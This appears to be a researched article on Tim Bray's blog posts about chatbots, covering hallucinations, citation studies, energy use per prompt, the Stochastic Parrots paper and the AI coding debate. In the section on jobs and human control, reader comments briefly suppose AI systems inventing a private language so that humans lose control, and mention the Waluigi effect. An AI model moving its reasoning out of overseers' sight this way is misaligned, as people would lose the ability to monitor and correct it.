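# Tim Bray's early reactions to ChatGPT and generative AI

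## Bray's background and his first tests of chatbots, to March 2023

Tim Bray is a Canadian software developer and a co-author of XML, a standard format for structuring documents and exchanging data between programs. He has kept a personal blog, *ongoing*, since 2003. He stayed out of the argument that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and first wrote about chatbots on his blog in March 2023. In "The LLM Problem" (2023), he asked whether the programs were a dangerous distraction or a sign of a bright future, and answered that he was "dubious but uncertain". He returned to the subject at length in "AI Angst", which focuses on cost. He has since written about AI-generated code and about a financial bubble that he expects to burst.

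"The LLM Problem" is dated March 14, 2023. The first reader comments are from March 17, so Bray may have posted it a few days after he began writing. "AI Angst" is dated June 6, 2025, when the technology was at a different stage. "The LLM Problem" is the only 2023 post in the AI section of his blog. The next post in that section is a trial of Meta's assistant, built on a model from 2024.

Both posts concern the large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the program calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to follow, adds it, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete. It produces essays, verse and computer code the same way. Training stores what the model learns as billions of numbers, without recording which document supplied which fact. A model that answers from training alone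 therefore has no source to cite, and it can make a false statement in the same tone as a true one. False statements that a model presents as fact are called hallucinations.

A search-grounded chatbot turns the user's question into web search queries, passes text from the results to the LLM along with the question, and has the LLM write a reply with links to the pages. Microsoft's Bing chat, which opened to a waiting list in February 2023 and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, was an early example. Microsoft later renamed it Copilot.

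### Career and earlier encounters with AI

Much of Bray's career involved finding and structuring text. In 1987 he became manager of a University of Waterloo project to put the Oxford English Dictionary into electronic form. Two years later he co-founded Open Text to sell the search engine that the project used, and in 1995 the company launched one of the first popular commercial web search engines. He co-edited the XML specification at the World Wide Web Consortium between 1996 and 1999. He was director of web technologies at Sun Microsystems from 2004 to 2010, then spent four years at Google working on the Android phone system and methods for logging in to websites.

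In December 2014 Bray joined Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, and rose to vice president. He resigned in May 2020 because Amazon had fired employees who raised concerns about warehouse safety during the pandemic. His career let him judge search results and the running of large computer systems from experience, but he had no such background in machine learning and called his understanding of LLMs shallow.

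By his own account, Bray also had an attitude problem about AI. His first software job, in the 1980s, coincided with the excitement over Fifth-Generation computing. This Japanese government program aimed to build machines that would reason by running Prolog, a programming language based on formal logic, at enormous speed. Bray could not follow the case for it and concluded that it was worthless. The program did disappoint, but he admits that he was right more or less by accident, since he knew nothing about the subject. In the 1990s he also dismissed "knowledge-based systems", programs that applied rules gathered from human experts.

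Bray changed his mind about machine learning in 2019, while working at Amazon next to the team behind a service that adds and removes rented servers as a customer's traffic rises and falls. The team was building a model to forecast that traffic, so that new servers would be running before a surge arrived. Tuning took a very long time, but the model eventually predicted traffic 72 hours ahead with an accuracy that Bray called frightening. He concluded that machine learning, unlike blockchain, was useful for at least something.

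Bray's post "Living With Models" also predates his interest in chatbots. In it he observed that people were dealing with the output of machine-learning software more and more often, and that they could spot it with a little practice.

### The trials of March 2023

Bray tried two systems. He called one GPT-3, a name people then used loosely for several OpenAI models, and did not specify a version. The other was Bing chat, which he got access to through the waiting list a few days before Microsoft opened it to everyone. His trials were informal, with no fixed set of questions and no second judge. Their main merit is that he asked about things he knew well enough to grade the answers.

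Bray began by asking GPT-3 to imitate him. He had put more than two million words on the web since 2003, and according to the chatbot, its training data included some of them. This is weak evidence, because an LLM cannot look up what was in its training data. When Bray asked what Tim Bray thinks about a subject, or for a paragraph in his style, he recognized nothing in the output.

Bray next tested GPT-3 on two small areas of history he had studied: the sexuality of T.E. Lawrence, the British officer known for his part in the Arab Revolt, and the Demerara rebellion, an 1823 uprising of enslaved people in what is now Guyana. GPT-3 gave a serviceable elementary introduction to each, but on specific facts it was, in his words, "horribly and confidently wrong".

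Bing chat did much better on the same two subjects. Bray found no gross errors, only a small mistake in the order of events. But the reply on Lawrence repeated, almost word for word, some sentences he had added to Wikipedia. He was not sure this was wrong, since the passage met Wikipedia's standards for citation. The copying does weaken the test, because on those points he was checking the chatbot against its own source.

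To test style, Bray had Bing describe Seattle in the manner of one writer after another. The early attempts have some character. Shakespeare's is the prologue to *Romeo and Juliet* with Seattle in place of Verona, and Bray thought the first sentence or two of each piece tended to be the best part. The later paragraphs grew more alike. Those for Ursula Le Guin, Leonard Cohen, Aristophanes and Denis Johnson all compare the falling rain to something, fill the streets with some sound, and have the mountains rise. Bray cut the later entries short because their second halves had become nearly identical. The repetition had started before then, as the paragraphs in the styles of the novelist Samuel R. Delany and "Bing chat" match word for word. A likely cause is that an LLM predicts from everything already in the conversation, including its own earlier paragraphs, so each repetition makes the next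 more probable.

In his last trial, Bray asked Bing how to get around a limitation of the programming language Go. A common way to remove duplicates from a list in Go is to use each item as a key in a lookup table, which holds any key only once. Go does not allow this for a struct (a record with several fields) if one of the fields is a slice (a list of variable length), because the language has no built-in test for whether two slices are equal. Bing found useful discussions that Bray had missed, and he compared this to automating a search of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. He had not yet asked a chatbot to write a program for him.

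### What the footnotes were worth

Bray's opinion of Bing depended on its footnotes. He could mostly accept errors from a new technology, but he objected that GPT-3 gave no warning, cited no sources and offered no measure of confidence, and he doubted that such a "smoothed-out voice from nowhere" deserved attention. Bing's replies included links, and while it worked it displayed messages about what it was searching for. Bray could not tell whether those messages reflected what the program was doing, but he followed the links and found that the pages were consistent with the replies. He was suddenly willing to think of the chatbot as a "mostly-safe maybe-useful tool".

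Later research supports him on the value of search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC reporting to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. The four best answered more than 90% correctly. When the researchers switched search off, accuracy fell to between 51% and 61%. The multiple-choice format made the test easier. In a one-day comparison, average accuracy dropped from 87% to about 70% without answer options.

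Current systems do cite mainly what their displayed searches find, which is evidence that the searches are real. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with the record of each search. At most about 5% of the cited addresses came from outside the search results, and only 1–2% of citations were invented.

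A real link can still fail to support the sentence it follows. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC, is one of the largest international checks by human readers. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 replies from the free versions of four assistants, collected in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of replies, meaning links that did not support the claim, missing links or false attributions. A reviewer at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called decorative citations "ceremonial citations". Google's Gemini accounted for many of the sourcing problems, with a rate of 72%, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Perplexity and Copilot, the successor to the chatbot Bray had tried.

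The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. On the BBC's questions alone, Copilot's rate of significant sourcing problems fell from 27% in December 2024 to 10% about six months later, though the methods and the versions tested differed somewhat between the two rounds. The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

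Estimates from automated checks vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. One method takes only claims with links and checks whether the linked pages support them. By that measure, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports accuracy from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined statements across whole answers and found that between 54% and 97.5% lacked support in the research modes of four products, including Copilot. Copilot's research mode gave only 0.3 citations per statement, so most of its statements had no link to check. Amani and colleagues' result falls between these extremes. They found that at least 15–20% of claims had no support in any page the chatbot had cited or retrieved, and those claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy.

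Medical answers show the same weakness. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the cited sources. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites this result alongside a possible explanation. Van Dort and Heuss traced the workings of a search-grounded model in 2026 and found that its decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI summaries above Google's search results and found one with an instruction to keep a child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

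Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relation between how often a chatbot cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its replies and answered 85% of questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links in 85% of replies and answered 94% of questions correctly.

Bray opened the footnotes and read the linked pages. This exposes unsupported claims, but it can miss an answer that accurately repeats the wrong source. In the EBU study, Copilot's answer to a question about bird flu included a claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The linked BBC article did report one, but it was from 2006. Suzgun and colleagues attribute about a third of all errors in their test to pages that covered the right topic but differed in detail from the report in question.

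Most people seem to check less than Bray did. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people grew more confident when an answer came with sources. Those who verified the sources became better at telling when to rely on the answer, although some still trusted it too much. Bray's change of mind was reasonable because he knew the subject and read the links. Readers who do neither get a good deal of reassurance from the same footnotes, but much less protection against wrong answers.

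Chatbots have done less to address his other two complaints, about warnings and confidence, than the one about sources. The four assistants in the EBU study declined to answer only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier round, and reviewers repeatedly remarked on how certain the replies sounded. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots left 31% of its questions about the news unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later, after they adopted live web search. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that any had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had recently spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

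## "The LLM Problem" and its readers, March 2023

Bray describes his trials in roughly the first half of "The LLM Problem" and asks in the second half whether the technology is a good idea at all. He tells readers not to post an opinion until they have read *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a ten-page paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021).

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," University of Washington computational linguist Emily Bender, AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and two co-authors asked whether language models could be too big. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper, which appeared 20 months before ChatGPT, when GPT-3 was the best-known large model. Bray took three criticisms from it: LLMs use too much energy, their training data contains a lot of abuse, and they draw researchers away from language understanding. He agreed with the first, grew gloomier about the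 second as he thought it through, and had mixed feelings about the third.

Twelve comments appeared under the post between March 17 and 20, and several dispute these points. The post seems to have drawn little discussion elsewhere, with no obvious thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and no replies on other blogs.

### The cost of computing

Bender and colleagues draw much of their evidence on energy from an earlier study by Emma Strubell and others. It estimated that one training run, which included an automated search for a better model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Bender and colleagues also object that some of the people harmed by climate change don't benefit from the models. Climate change threatens the Maldives, for example, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language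 spoken there.

Bray quotes the paper's figure of a 300,000-fold increase in six years in the computation used to train the largest models. The figure counts calculations, not electricity, and it leaves out inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The paper mentions inference only briefly, as something that might outweigh training in the long run. Bray added his own complaint that companies underpay people in poor countries to check the models' output.

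Bray's own evidence was that replies took several seconds, from which he concluded, given his background in cloud computing, that "it's really freaking expensive!" He had asked Bing how *Deep Space Nine* and *Babylon 5*, two 1990s television series set on space stations, were related, and it answered with details about softball games. Bray liked the answer but thought the amount of electricity it had probably used was shocking. He added that low costs might change his increasingly negative view.

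Two readers told him that costs were already falling. A commenter called KL pointed to more efficient chips, OpenAI's claims of large savings, and people compressing Meta's LLaMA model to run on small machines. KL also argued that developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over every later use. Massimo Morelli mentioned Alpaca, a Stanford project that adapted a small version of LLaMA to follow instructions, using examples that an OpenAI model had generated.

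Good evidence for this appeared that same week. On March 16 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted on his blog that a developer had a seven-billion-parameter model running on a laptop at 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. But such models were much weaker than GPT-4, so they did not show that a good chatbot would become cheap.

### Energy per prompt

The time a reply takes is a poor measure of the energy it uses, because a server can work on many people's requests at once. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that, on one set of equipment, an agent that had to finish each step before starting the next used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded server.

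The researcher Alex de Vries estimated later in 2023 that a ChatGPT request used about 3 watt-hours (Wh). *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, compares this with Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh for a web search. Bray therefore had some reason to think a chatbot extravagant compared with a search engine. But "shocking" was too strong in absolute terms, since 3 Wh runs a 100-watt television for less than two minutes.

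In August 2025, Google published a measurement from its own data centers in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Google recorded the power used by the machines that serve the Gemini app, including idle machines kept in reserve, added an allowance for cooling and other overheads, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, including 0.14 Wh for AI chips and 0.06 Wh for the processors and memory around them.

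This was 33 times less than a year earlier, which implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024. So KL's forecast was right, but Bray's impression of the chatbots of 2023 may also have been more accurate than it seems from today's figures. Google was reporting on its own product, but other estimates are similar. Bahi found five for ordinary use of ChatGPT, Gemini or a comparable system, all between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

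At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, someone who sends 20 prompts a day uses 4.8 Wh a day, or about 1.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. The same electricity would run the television for 17 and a half hours, and it costs about 29 cents at the US household price that Bahi uses.

The calculation assumes every prompt is typical. Google chose the median because a small share of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, so a person who asks long or difficult questions will use more. The figure also excludes the energy used for training, so it does not test KL's point about spreading out that energy use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an older estimate that inference made up about three fifths of the energy Google used for machine learning. If the same split applied to Gemini, training would raise the year's total to about 2.9 kWh.

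Other kinds of use cost far more:

| Daily use | Energy per task | Energy per year | Source of energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 typical text prompts, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 1.75 kWh | Elsworth and colleagues |
| 20 prompts at the 2023 estimate | 3 Wh | 21.9 kWh | de Vries, in Bahi |
| 20 answers from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 34.3 kWh | Bahi |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 54.8 kWh | Bahi |

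A reasoning model generates a long stretch of working before its answer. The user may never see much of it, but every token takes energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* compared the same problems with extended thinking on and off. Thinking produced 21–75% more tokens at almost exactly the same energy per token, so total energy rose in proportion to length. In Bahi's comparison, a reasoning answer uses about 14 times as much energy as a short chat answer. This gap is much wider because the comparison covers different models and tasks. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning figure come from a single modeling study, and the estimates range from 1.1 to 34 Wh.

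The choice of model also matters. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* found that models scoring above 80% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, used between 1.5 and 50 Wh of chip energy per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware.

A coding agent is a program that has an LLM write code, runs and tests it, and tries again when it fails. One request can set off many calls to the model, and each call processes the conversation so far, including the code and test results. Providers save some of the intermediate calculations, so rereading takes less computation, but the volume of text is large. One analyst whose figures Bahi includes estimated the energy use at 39 Wh per million tokens of saved text and 1,950 Wh per million tokens of new output. At those rates, an agent that rereads two million tokens and writes 20,000 would use 78 Wh on reading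 and 39 Wh on writing.

The 150 Wh in the table is the least certain of these figures. It comes from one analysis, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, and all the agent estimates in the database come from two people's records of their own use. No provider discloses how much energy it takes to reread saved text. Even at the bottom of the range, one agent task uses as much electricity as 250 typical Gemini prompts. Bray's complaint about energy now applies more to agents than to the kind of chatbot he was criticizing.

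### The quality of the training data

Bender and colleagues argue that a huge collection of web text still comes from a narrow sample of people. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an earlier model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Researchers who examined the GPT-2 training data found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had since banned.

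Filters can narrow the sample further. The developers of another large dataset dropped every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but also pages by and for LGBTQ people. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the developers can document.

Bray was less worried about this at first. The internet was full of abuse and lies before LLMs existed, and people were making slow progress against both. He did not see why bad models should be a worse problem than bad people. He also thought the solution was clearly for developers to select their training data carefully and be open about what it contains.

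Bray then considered the incentives. OpenAI was not open about its data, and a company already paying for expensive computing would be tempted to save money on text. "On the Internet, the truth is paywalled and the bullshit is free," he wrote. Readers liked this line best, and one of them, Geoff Arnold, planned to print it on a T-shirt.

Russell Beattie called this view of the data "pure cynicism". He listed what else is free online, including Wikipedia, patents, research papers, out-of-copyright books, university courses and all open-source code, and said it vastly outweighed the rubbish. He gave no figures, but Bray's slogan does leave out this material. Bray had written part of the Wikipedia article that Bing repeated to him.

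Beattie's list does not answer the paper's main objection, which is about whose views the text contains. Bender and colleagues cite surveys that found between 8.8% and 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Another commenter, signing as LLM Skeptic, noted that many pirated books were also online and accused OpenAI of ignoring copyright. If LLM Skeptic was right, a paywall would not keep good writing out of a training set, and Bray was wrong to assume that companies had to choose between paying for quality and settling for rubbish.

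### Whether the programs understand anything

In their third criticism, which concerns research, Bender and colleagues argue that LLMs do well on tests of language understanding without understanding anything. When researchers changed test questions to remove accidental clues, the models no longer did well. Those experiments used models much smaller than GPT-4, but the paper also argues that models of any size lack understanding because their training text contains only the form of language, not what the words refer to. The paper calls an LLM a "stochastic parrot" because it combines pieces of text by probability ("stochastic" means governed by chance) and "without any reference to meaning".

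Bender had made the case before. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a magazine profile of Bender, mentions the "octopus paper" she wrote with the linguist Alexander Koller in 2020. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages from the patterns alone. It can keep up small talk, but it can't help when one of them describes an approaching bear and asks what to do, because it has never connected the words with things.

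Bray said he lacked the technical depth to judge. The statistical methods seemed to him a bit of a kludge, a programmer's word for an inelegant fix that works, but so did human intelligence. He had long believed that intelligence and language are closely linked. If anyone hired him to build artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, he would start with language and use whatever methods were at hand.

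Bray was more definite about the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument he called "just wrong". Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers convince people outside that the person understands Chinese, but the person understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Bray answered that once a system convinces educated, skeptical observers that they are talking to a real intelligence, the only safe assumption is that they are.

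This does not refute Searle, who already grants in his story that the answers are convincing. Bray's rule is about how to treat a machine when nobody can be sure, while Searle's claim is about what happens inside it. The rule also depends on observers who are hard to fool. Bender and colleagues argue that people habitually read meaning into fluent text, and a MetaFilter discussion, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), includes an old example. ELIZA, a simple program of the 1960s, mostly turned users' own words back into questions, yet its inventor's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

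Bray also recommended a video by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who believes that chatbots partly understand what they discuss. He found it wise and funny but was not sure it had entirely convinced him. Hossenfelder holds that comparing a system's inputs and outputs is not enough to establish that it understands, which conflicts with Bray's own test, because that test relies on conversation alone.

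The MetaFilter discussion was about "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a *New York Times* essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues. They contrast ChatGPT, "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", with a human mind that learns from little data and looks for explanations. Bray thought the essay shallow and saw no reason why an AGI would have to make the same trade-offs as a human brain. His reader John Cowan went further and said ignoring Chomsky on linguistics was "the path of wisdom".

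Chomsky and his colleagues wrote in their essay that such programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone. A MetaFilter user tried the sentence on ChatGPT and got the correct explanation, that John is hard to communicate with because he will not listen. This result counts against the prediction, though it does not settle whether the program understands.

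Bray disagreed with the harshest critics' claim that LLMs are only fancy Markov chains, which he called a dangerous oversimplification. A simple Markov chain for text chooses the next word from a table that records which words have followed the last few. *Stochastic Parrots* itself makes a similar distinction between older models, which usually used the previous five words or fewer, and modern ones, which use far longer passages. A table could not cover passages that long, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of just five words, and almost none appear in any text. An LLM therefore has to calculate what might follow a passage that nobody has written before.

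### Bender's boycott and Bray's conclusions

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, the date on Bray's post. On Mastodon, Bender urged people not to test it, since this would give the company free labor, publicity and training data. When people asked how else researchers could study the model critically, she replied that researchers should study something else. She said people should assume that GPT-4 was "toxic trash" until OpenAI was open about the training data and the design. In a separate thread, she noted that the company had not disclosed the data, the carbon footprint, the architecture or the training method.

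The lack of disclosure is a problem for anyone testing a model, as Bray had found when he could not check whether GPT-3's training data included his writing. But a boycott leaves the company as the main judge of its own product. Bray quoted Bender at length and with respect, but he had already spent days with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, and he did not join the call for a boycott.

Bray ran a small poll on Mastodon about attitudes to the technology and took the result as a sign that Bender was not alone. His post shows the result as an image and gives no figures in the text. A later poll by Willison gives some idea of opinion on the same network. At the end of 2024, Willison asked people who had begun the year thinking that generative AI was useless hype whether they had changed their minds. Of the 583 who said they had held that view, 44% still did, 43% now found it slightly useful and 13%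 found it very useful. The respondents chose to answer one programmer's question, so the result is weak evidence of public opinion.

Bray expected some good applications, such as describing pictures aloud to blind people. Two readers thought he had missed the most important ones. Michael called GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, "occasionally stunningly good" and asked for Bray's opinion of it. He thought programming suited LLMs because there are a huge number of examples and correctness matters more than creativity. Michael posted the question twice, but Bray did not write about using AI for his own code until 2025.

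Beattie said that web searches and imitations of famous writers showed little of what the models could do. He thought the real advance was a model's ability to follow detailed instructions in plain language, which he described as programming without the details. This was a fair criticism of the trials, which had asked for little more than facts and imitations.

After 3,500 words, Bray still did not know what he thought, and he took some comfort in believing that nobody else did either. He doubted that the results justified the cost. He was sure that investors and technology executives had overreached and would waste billions on ideas from people who had been promoting cryptocurrency a month before. He would not bet his career on LLMs or ignore them.

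### Jobs and human control

Several readers worried about AI's effect on jobs, a bigger concern than cost. Beattie, the most enthusiastic of them, expected AI to do to office workers what machines had done to manual laborers. LLM Skeptic wrote that OpenAI's charter aimed at AI that could replace all economically valuable work (the charter says "most"). The commenter thought even partial success could make university unaffordable, because graduates would not find jobs to pay for it. LLM Skeptic wanted society to decide whether to go ahead and cited gene editing in humans as a case where it had chosen to stop.

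Al C imagined AI systems inventing a language better suited to thought than any human one, at which point people would have "completely lost control". Zaida Schneider quoted a 2000 warning by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that people tend to overestimate their ability to design reliable systems. Drew recommended an essay on the "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to behave well also makes it easier to provoke the opposite behavior. None of them offered evidence that 2023 models were close to escaping control.

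The dangers Bray discussed were wasted energy and money, abusive text and falsehoods. He did not argue for or against the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Bender, whose criticisms he took most seriously, openly scorned such larger fears. She mocked OpenAI for spending a page and a half of its GPT-4 paper on tests of whether the model would make and carry out long-term plans.

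## "AI Angst" and the debate over cost, June 2025

In "Meta.ai Oh My!" (2024), written thirteen months after "The LLM Problem", Bray tried another chatbot, Meta's newly released assistant built on its Llama 3 model. He asked it twice what Tim Bray thinks of Google. Between them, the two answers included a computer science career and a Google vice presidency that he never had, a post called "Goodbye, Google" that he never wrote, and a quoted phrase that appears nowhere on his blog. In his real farewell post, his only criticism of Google was the location of its headquarters.

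The "terrifyingly plausible" answers troubled Bray because they described things he might well have said or done, but hadn't. He then asked a range of general questions and got the same mixture of believable stories and serious factual errors. The Canadian education blogger Stephen Downes tried the experiment on himself. In *Meta.ai Oh My!*, Downes (2024) reported a short answer that was less wrong than the ones Bray got but misrepresented Downes's beliefs.

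Bray wanted chatbots to have error bars, which on a scientific graph show how far off a result might be. For a chatbot, this could mean stating a confidence that matches its record, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A reader, Pete Forman, feared that such figures would be as synthetic as the answers. A researcher could check the figures by grading thousands of answers, but someone reading a single answer could not.

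### Starting from the money

"AI Angst" begins with what companies are spending on the technology, then turns to what people do with it. Bray called himself a moderate on generative AI (genAI), his term for systems that produce text, images or code. He wrote that "there is a there there" and that not all of it was slop, but the cost troubled him more.

Bray gave three spending figures. Venture capitalists had put $306 billion into AI startups. Google planned $75 billion of capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and Bray guessed that Google accounted for at most a quarter of the cloud industry's total. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote of a $7 trillion race to build data centers. These figures can't be added together, because the first is money already invested, the second is one company's plan for a year, and the third is a worldwide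 forecast up to 2030 that includes data centers for ordinary computing.

Bray concluded that hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of fear and desire lay behind the case for genAI: fear that the investment would never pay off, and desire for a share if it did. He advised readers to keep this in mind whenever they heard a sales pitch. In his post "LLMM", he had already made fun of phone advertising built around AI, calling it "Large Language Mobile Marketing". The advice is sensible, but it doesn't help readers judge whether a product works, since sellers would feel the same pressure either way. It is a reason to seek out people with less to gain, as Bray did when he turned to programming.

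His best example of the gap between spending and income came from his family's Google Workspace account, a paid package of email and office software. The price had risen from $6 to $7 per user per month, and Google linked the increase to the value that its Gemini models added. Bray asked whether an extra dollar a month could make the technology worthwhile as a business. At $12 a year per user, recovering $75 billion in a single year would take 6.25 billion users, about three quarters of the people on Earth.

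The sum leaves out the money Google earns from AI by renting computing power to other companies, selling subscriptions to Gemini and improving its advertising. The equipment also lasts for several years. Spread over five years, $75 billion comes to $15 billion a year, which 1.25 billion users could cover at a dollar a month. But if Google spent $75 billion every year, by the fifth year it would be paying for five batches of equipment at once, and the annual cost would be back to $75 billion. The sum also treats the extra dollar as pure profit, although Google has to pay for electricity and staff.

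Google soon spent more than it had planned. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported more than $90 billion of capex for 2025 and in February 2026 forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Its cloud division, which includes Workspace, took in almost $59 billion in 2025, far more than a dollar per user could bring in, though much of it came from services unrelated to genAI. Bray was right that small price increases could not pay for the building program, but they were never the main source of income.

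Jesús Flores, who had programmed in PHP for 15 years, commented that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, were worth far more to him than the $20 a month they cost. At that price, Google would need 312.5 million subscribers to cover its planned $75 billion in a year. If Google's plan was a quarter of the industry's spending, the whole industry would need 1.25 billion subscribers, many times the number of programmers. Flores's comment suggests that sellers could charge some customers more. Colin Nicholls expected the price to rise to $30 and then $60 once people depended on the tools.

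Bray doubted that sellers would have this power, because he expected more and more excellent open models, which anyone can download and run. A reader called Marc, who had just retired after more than 50 years in software, was already using one. He had spent about $1,000 on a home server and found Qwen2.5-Coder impressive for short pieces of code, though not for whole systems. Marc predicted that "Big AI" would crash because revenue would not arrive fast enough, and that open tools would be the basis of the next boom. If Marc was right, investors could lose their money while the technology remained useful and became cheaper.

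Bray also wanted every conversation about genAI to acknowledge its carbon emissions, which he put at "gigatons" without a calculation. Damon Hart-Davis, who worked on sustainability and was doing a PhD in it, said he recoiled from the technology almost entirely because of the climate. He had read that Google's AI answers used about a hundred times as much energy as an ordinary search, and he had nearly stopped using Google until he found a way to turn them off. That estimate was probably far too high for a typical answer, since by Google's figures a typical Gemini prompt in 2025 used no more energy than a web search had in 2009.

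Programmers on Hacker News also discussed the post, which received 183 points (the thread is mirrored on frontpage). One user, swyx, argued that extra people cost far more and emit far more carbon than an LLM doing work "that would otherwise not get done". But if nobody would have done the work, using the LLM only adds emissions. Another user, timr, made the better argument that the price of energy should reflect the damage it does, and that people should then decide which uses are worth paying for. This would work only if governments imposed such a price.

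### Coding and the quarrel over Ptacek

Bray was more positive about the use of LLMs in programming. He was "mostly in tune" with "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts", an essay by the programmer Thomas Ptacek published a few days earlier on the blog of Fly.io, a hosting company. Ptacek wrote that programmers had always been responsible for the code they added to a project, whoever or whatever wrote it. He considered reading other people's code part of the job, and thought that anyone who could not cope with an LLM's repetitive output lacked a skill. He told programmers worried about their jobs that their field was founded on automating other people's, and that free software had done the same to them, for example by providing databases that people once had to pay for.

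The essay caused a lot of argument. Willison counted 695 comments on Hacker News within two hours, and the site's *My AI skeptic friends are all nuts* thread had 2,229 points after a day. Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* quoted another critic, Baldur Bjarnason, who found the essay "full of half-baked ideas and shoddy reasoning".

Talented programmers whose integrity Bray trusted persuaded him by repeatedly saying that LLMs helped them get work done. He thought it very unlikely that they were all lying or fooled. Their accounts are decent evidence that the tools were useful for something, but weaker evidence of how much time the tools saved, which honest people can easily misjudge.

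He also learned from Ptacek that coding agents deal with hallucinations by retrying, since code that calls an invented function fails to compile or fails its tests. Bray saw no harm in 25 attempts if the last one was correct. If each attempt independently had a one-in-ten chance of working, the chance that at least one of 25 worked would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that gets a request wrong may repeat the mistake every time. An agent will also stop at wrong code if the tests miss the error. Each attempt uses computing power, and Bray complained that the programmers in this discussion seemed not to care about cost or carbon.

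Bray had heard that agents were especially good at Go, a small language whose users tend to write code the same way, but he called this anecdotal. Go programmers on Hacker News mostly agreed that agents were good at Go, though one found that the models' code did not follow some of the language's usual design habits.

Mark Levison, a commenter on the blog, worried about code quality. He cited a study of code from 2023 by GitClear, a company that analyzes programmers' work. It found more copying and pasting, more code rewritten soon after it was added, and less reorganization of existing code than in earlier years. Levison expected the resulting technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) to destroy some companies in 2025. A comparison between years cannot show that AI caused the change, but it does point to a problem that programmers who feel more productive today might miss.

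On Hacker News, a user called lowsong attacked Bray for siding with Ptacek. Lowsong wrote that Ptacek had spent a week "getting dunked on in public" and that agreeing with him did not help Bray's credibility. When another user replied that this showed only that the essay was controversial, lowsong said Bray could hardly be a moderate if he agreed with such aggressive promotion. Ptacek, posting as tptacek, said the response had been split about 50/50, as he had expected, and that he was not very sensitive to being dunked on.

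Ptacek gave a more substantial answer to cratermoon, who complained that enthusiasts had been promising imminent breakthroughs for three years while progress brought diminishing returns. Ptacek asked whether someone who had been writing code with LLMs for six months was getting less out of them than at the start. Cratermoon cited a November 2024 news article about the limits of making models larger, which did not answer the question. Coding models kept improving quickly after June 2025, so Ptacek had the stronger argument.

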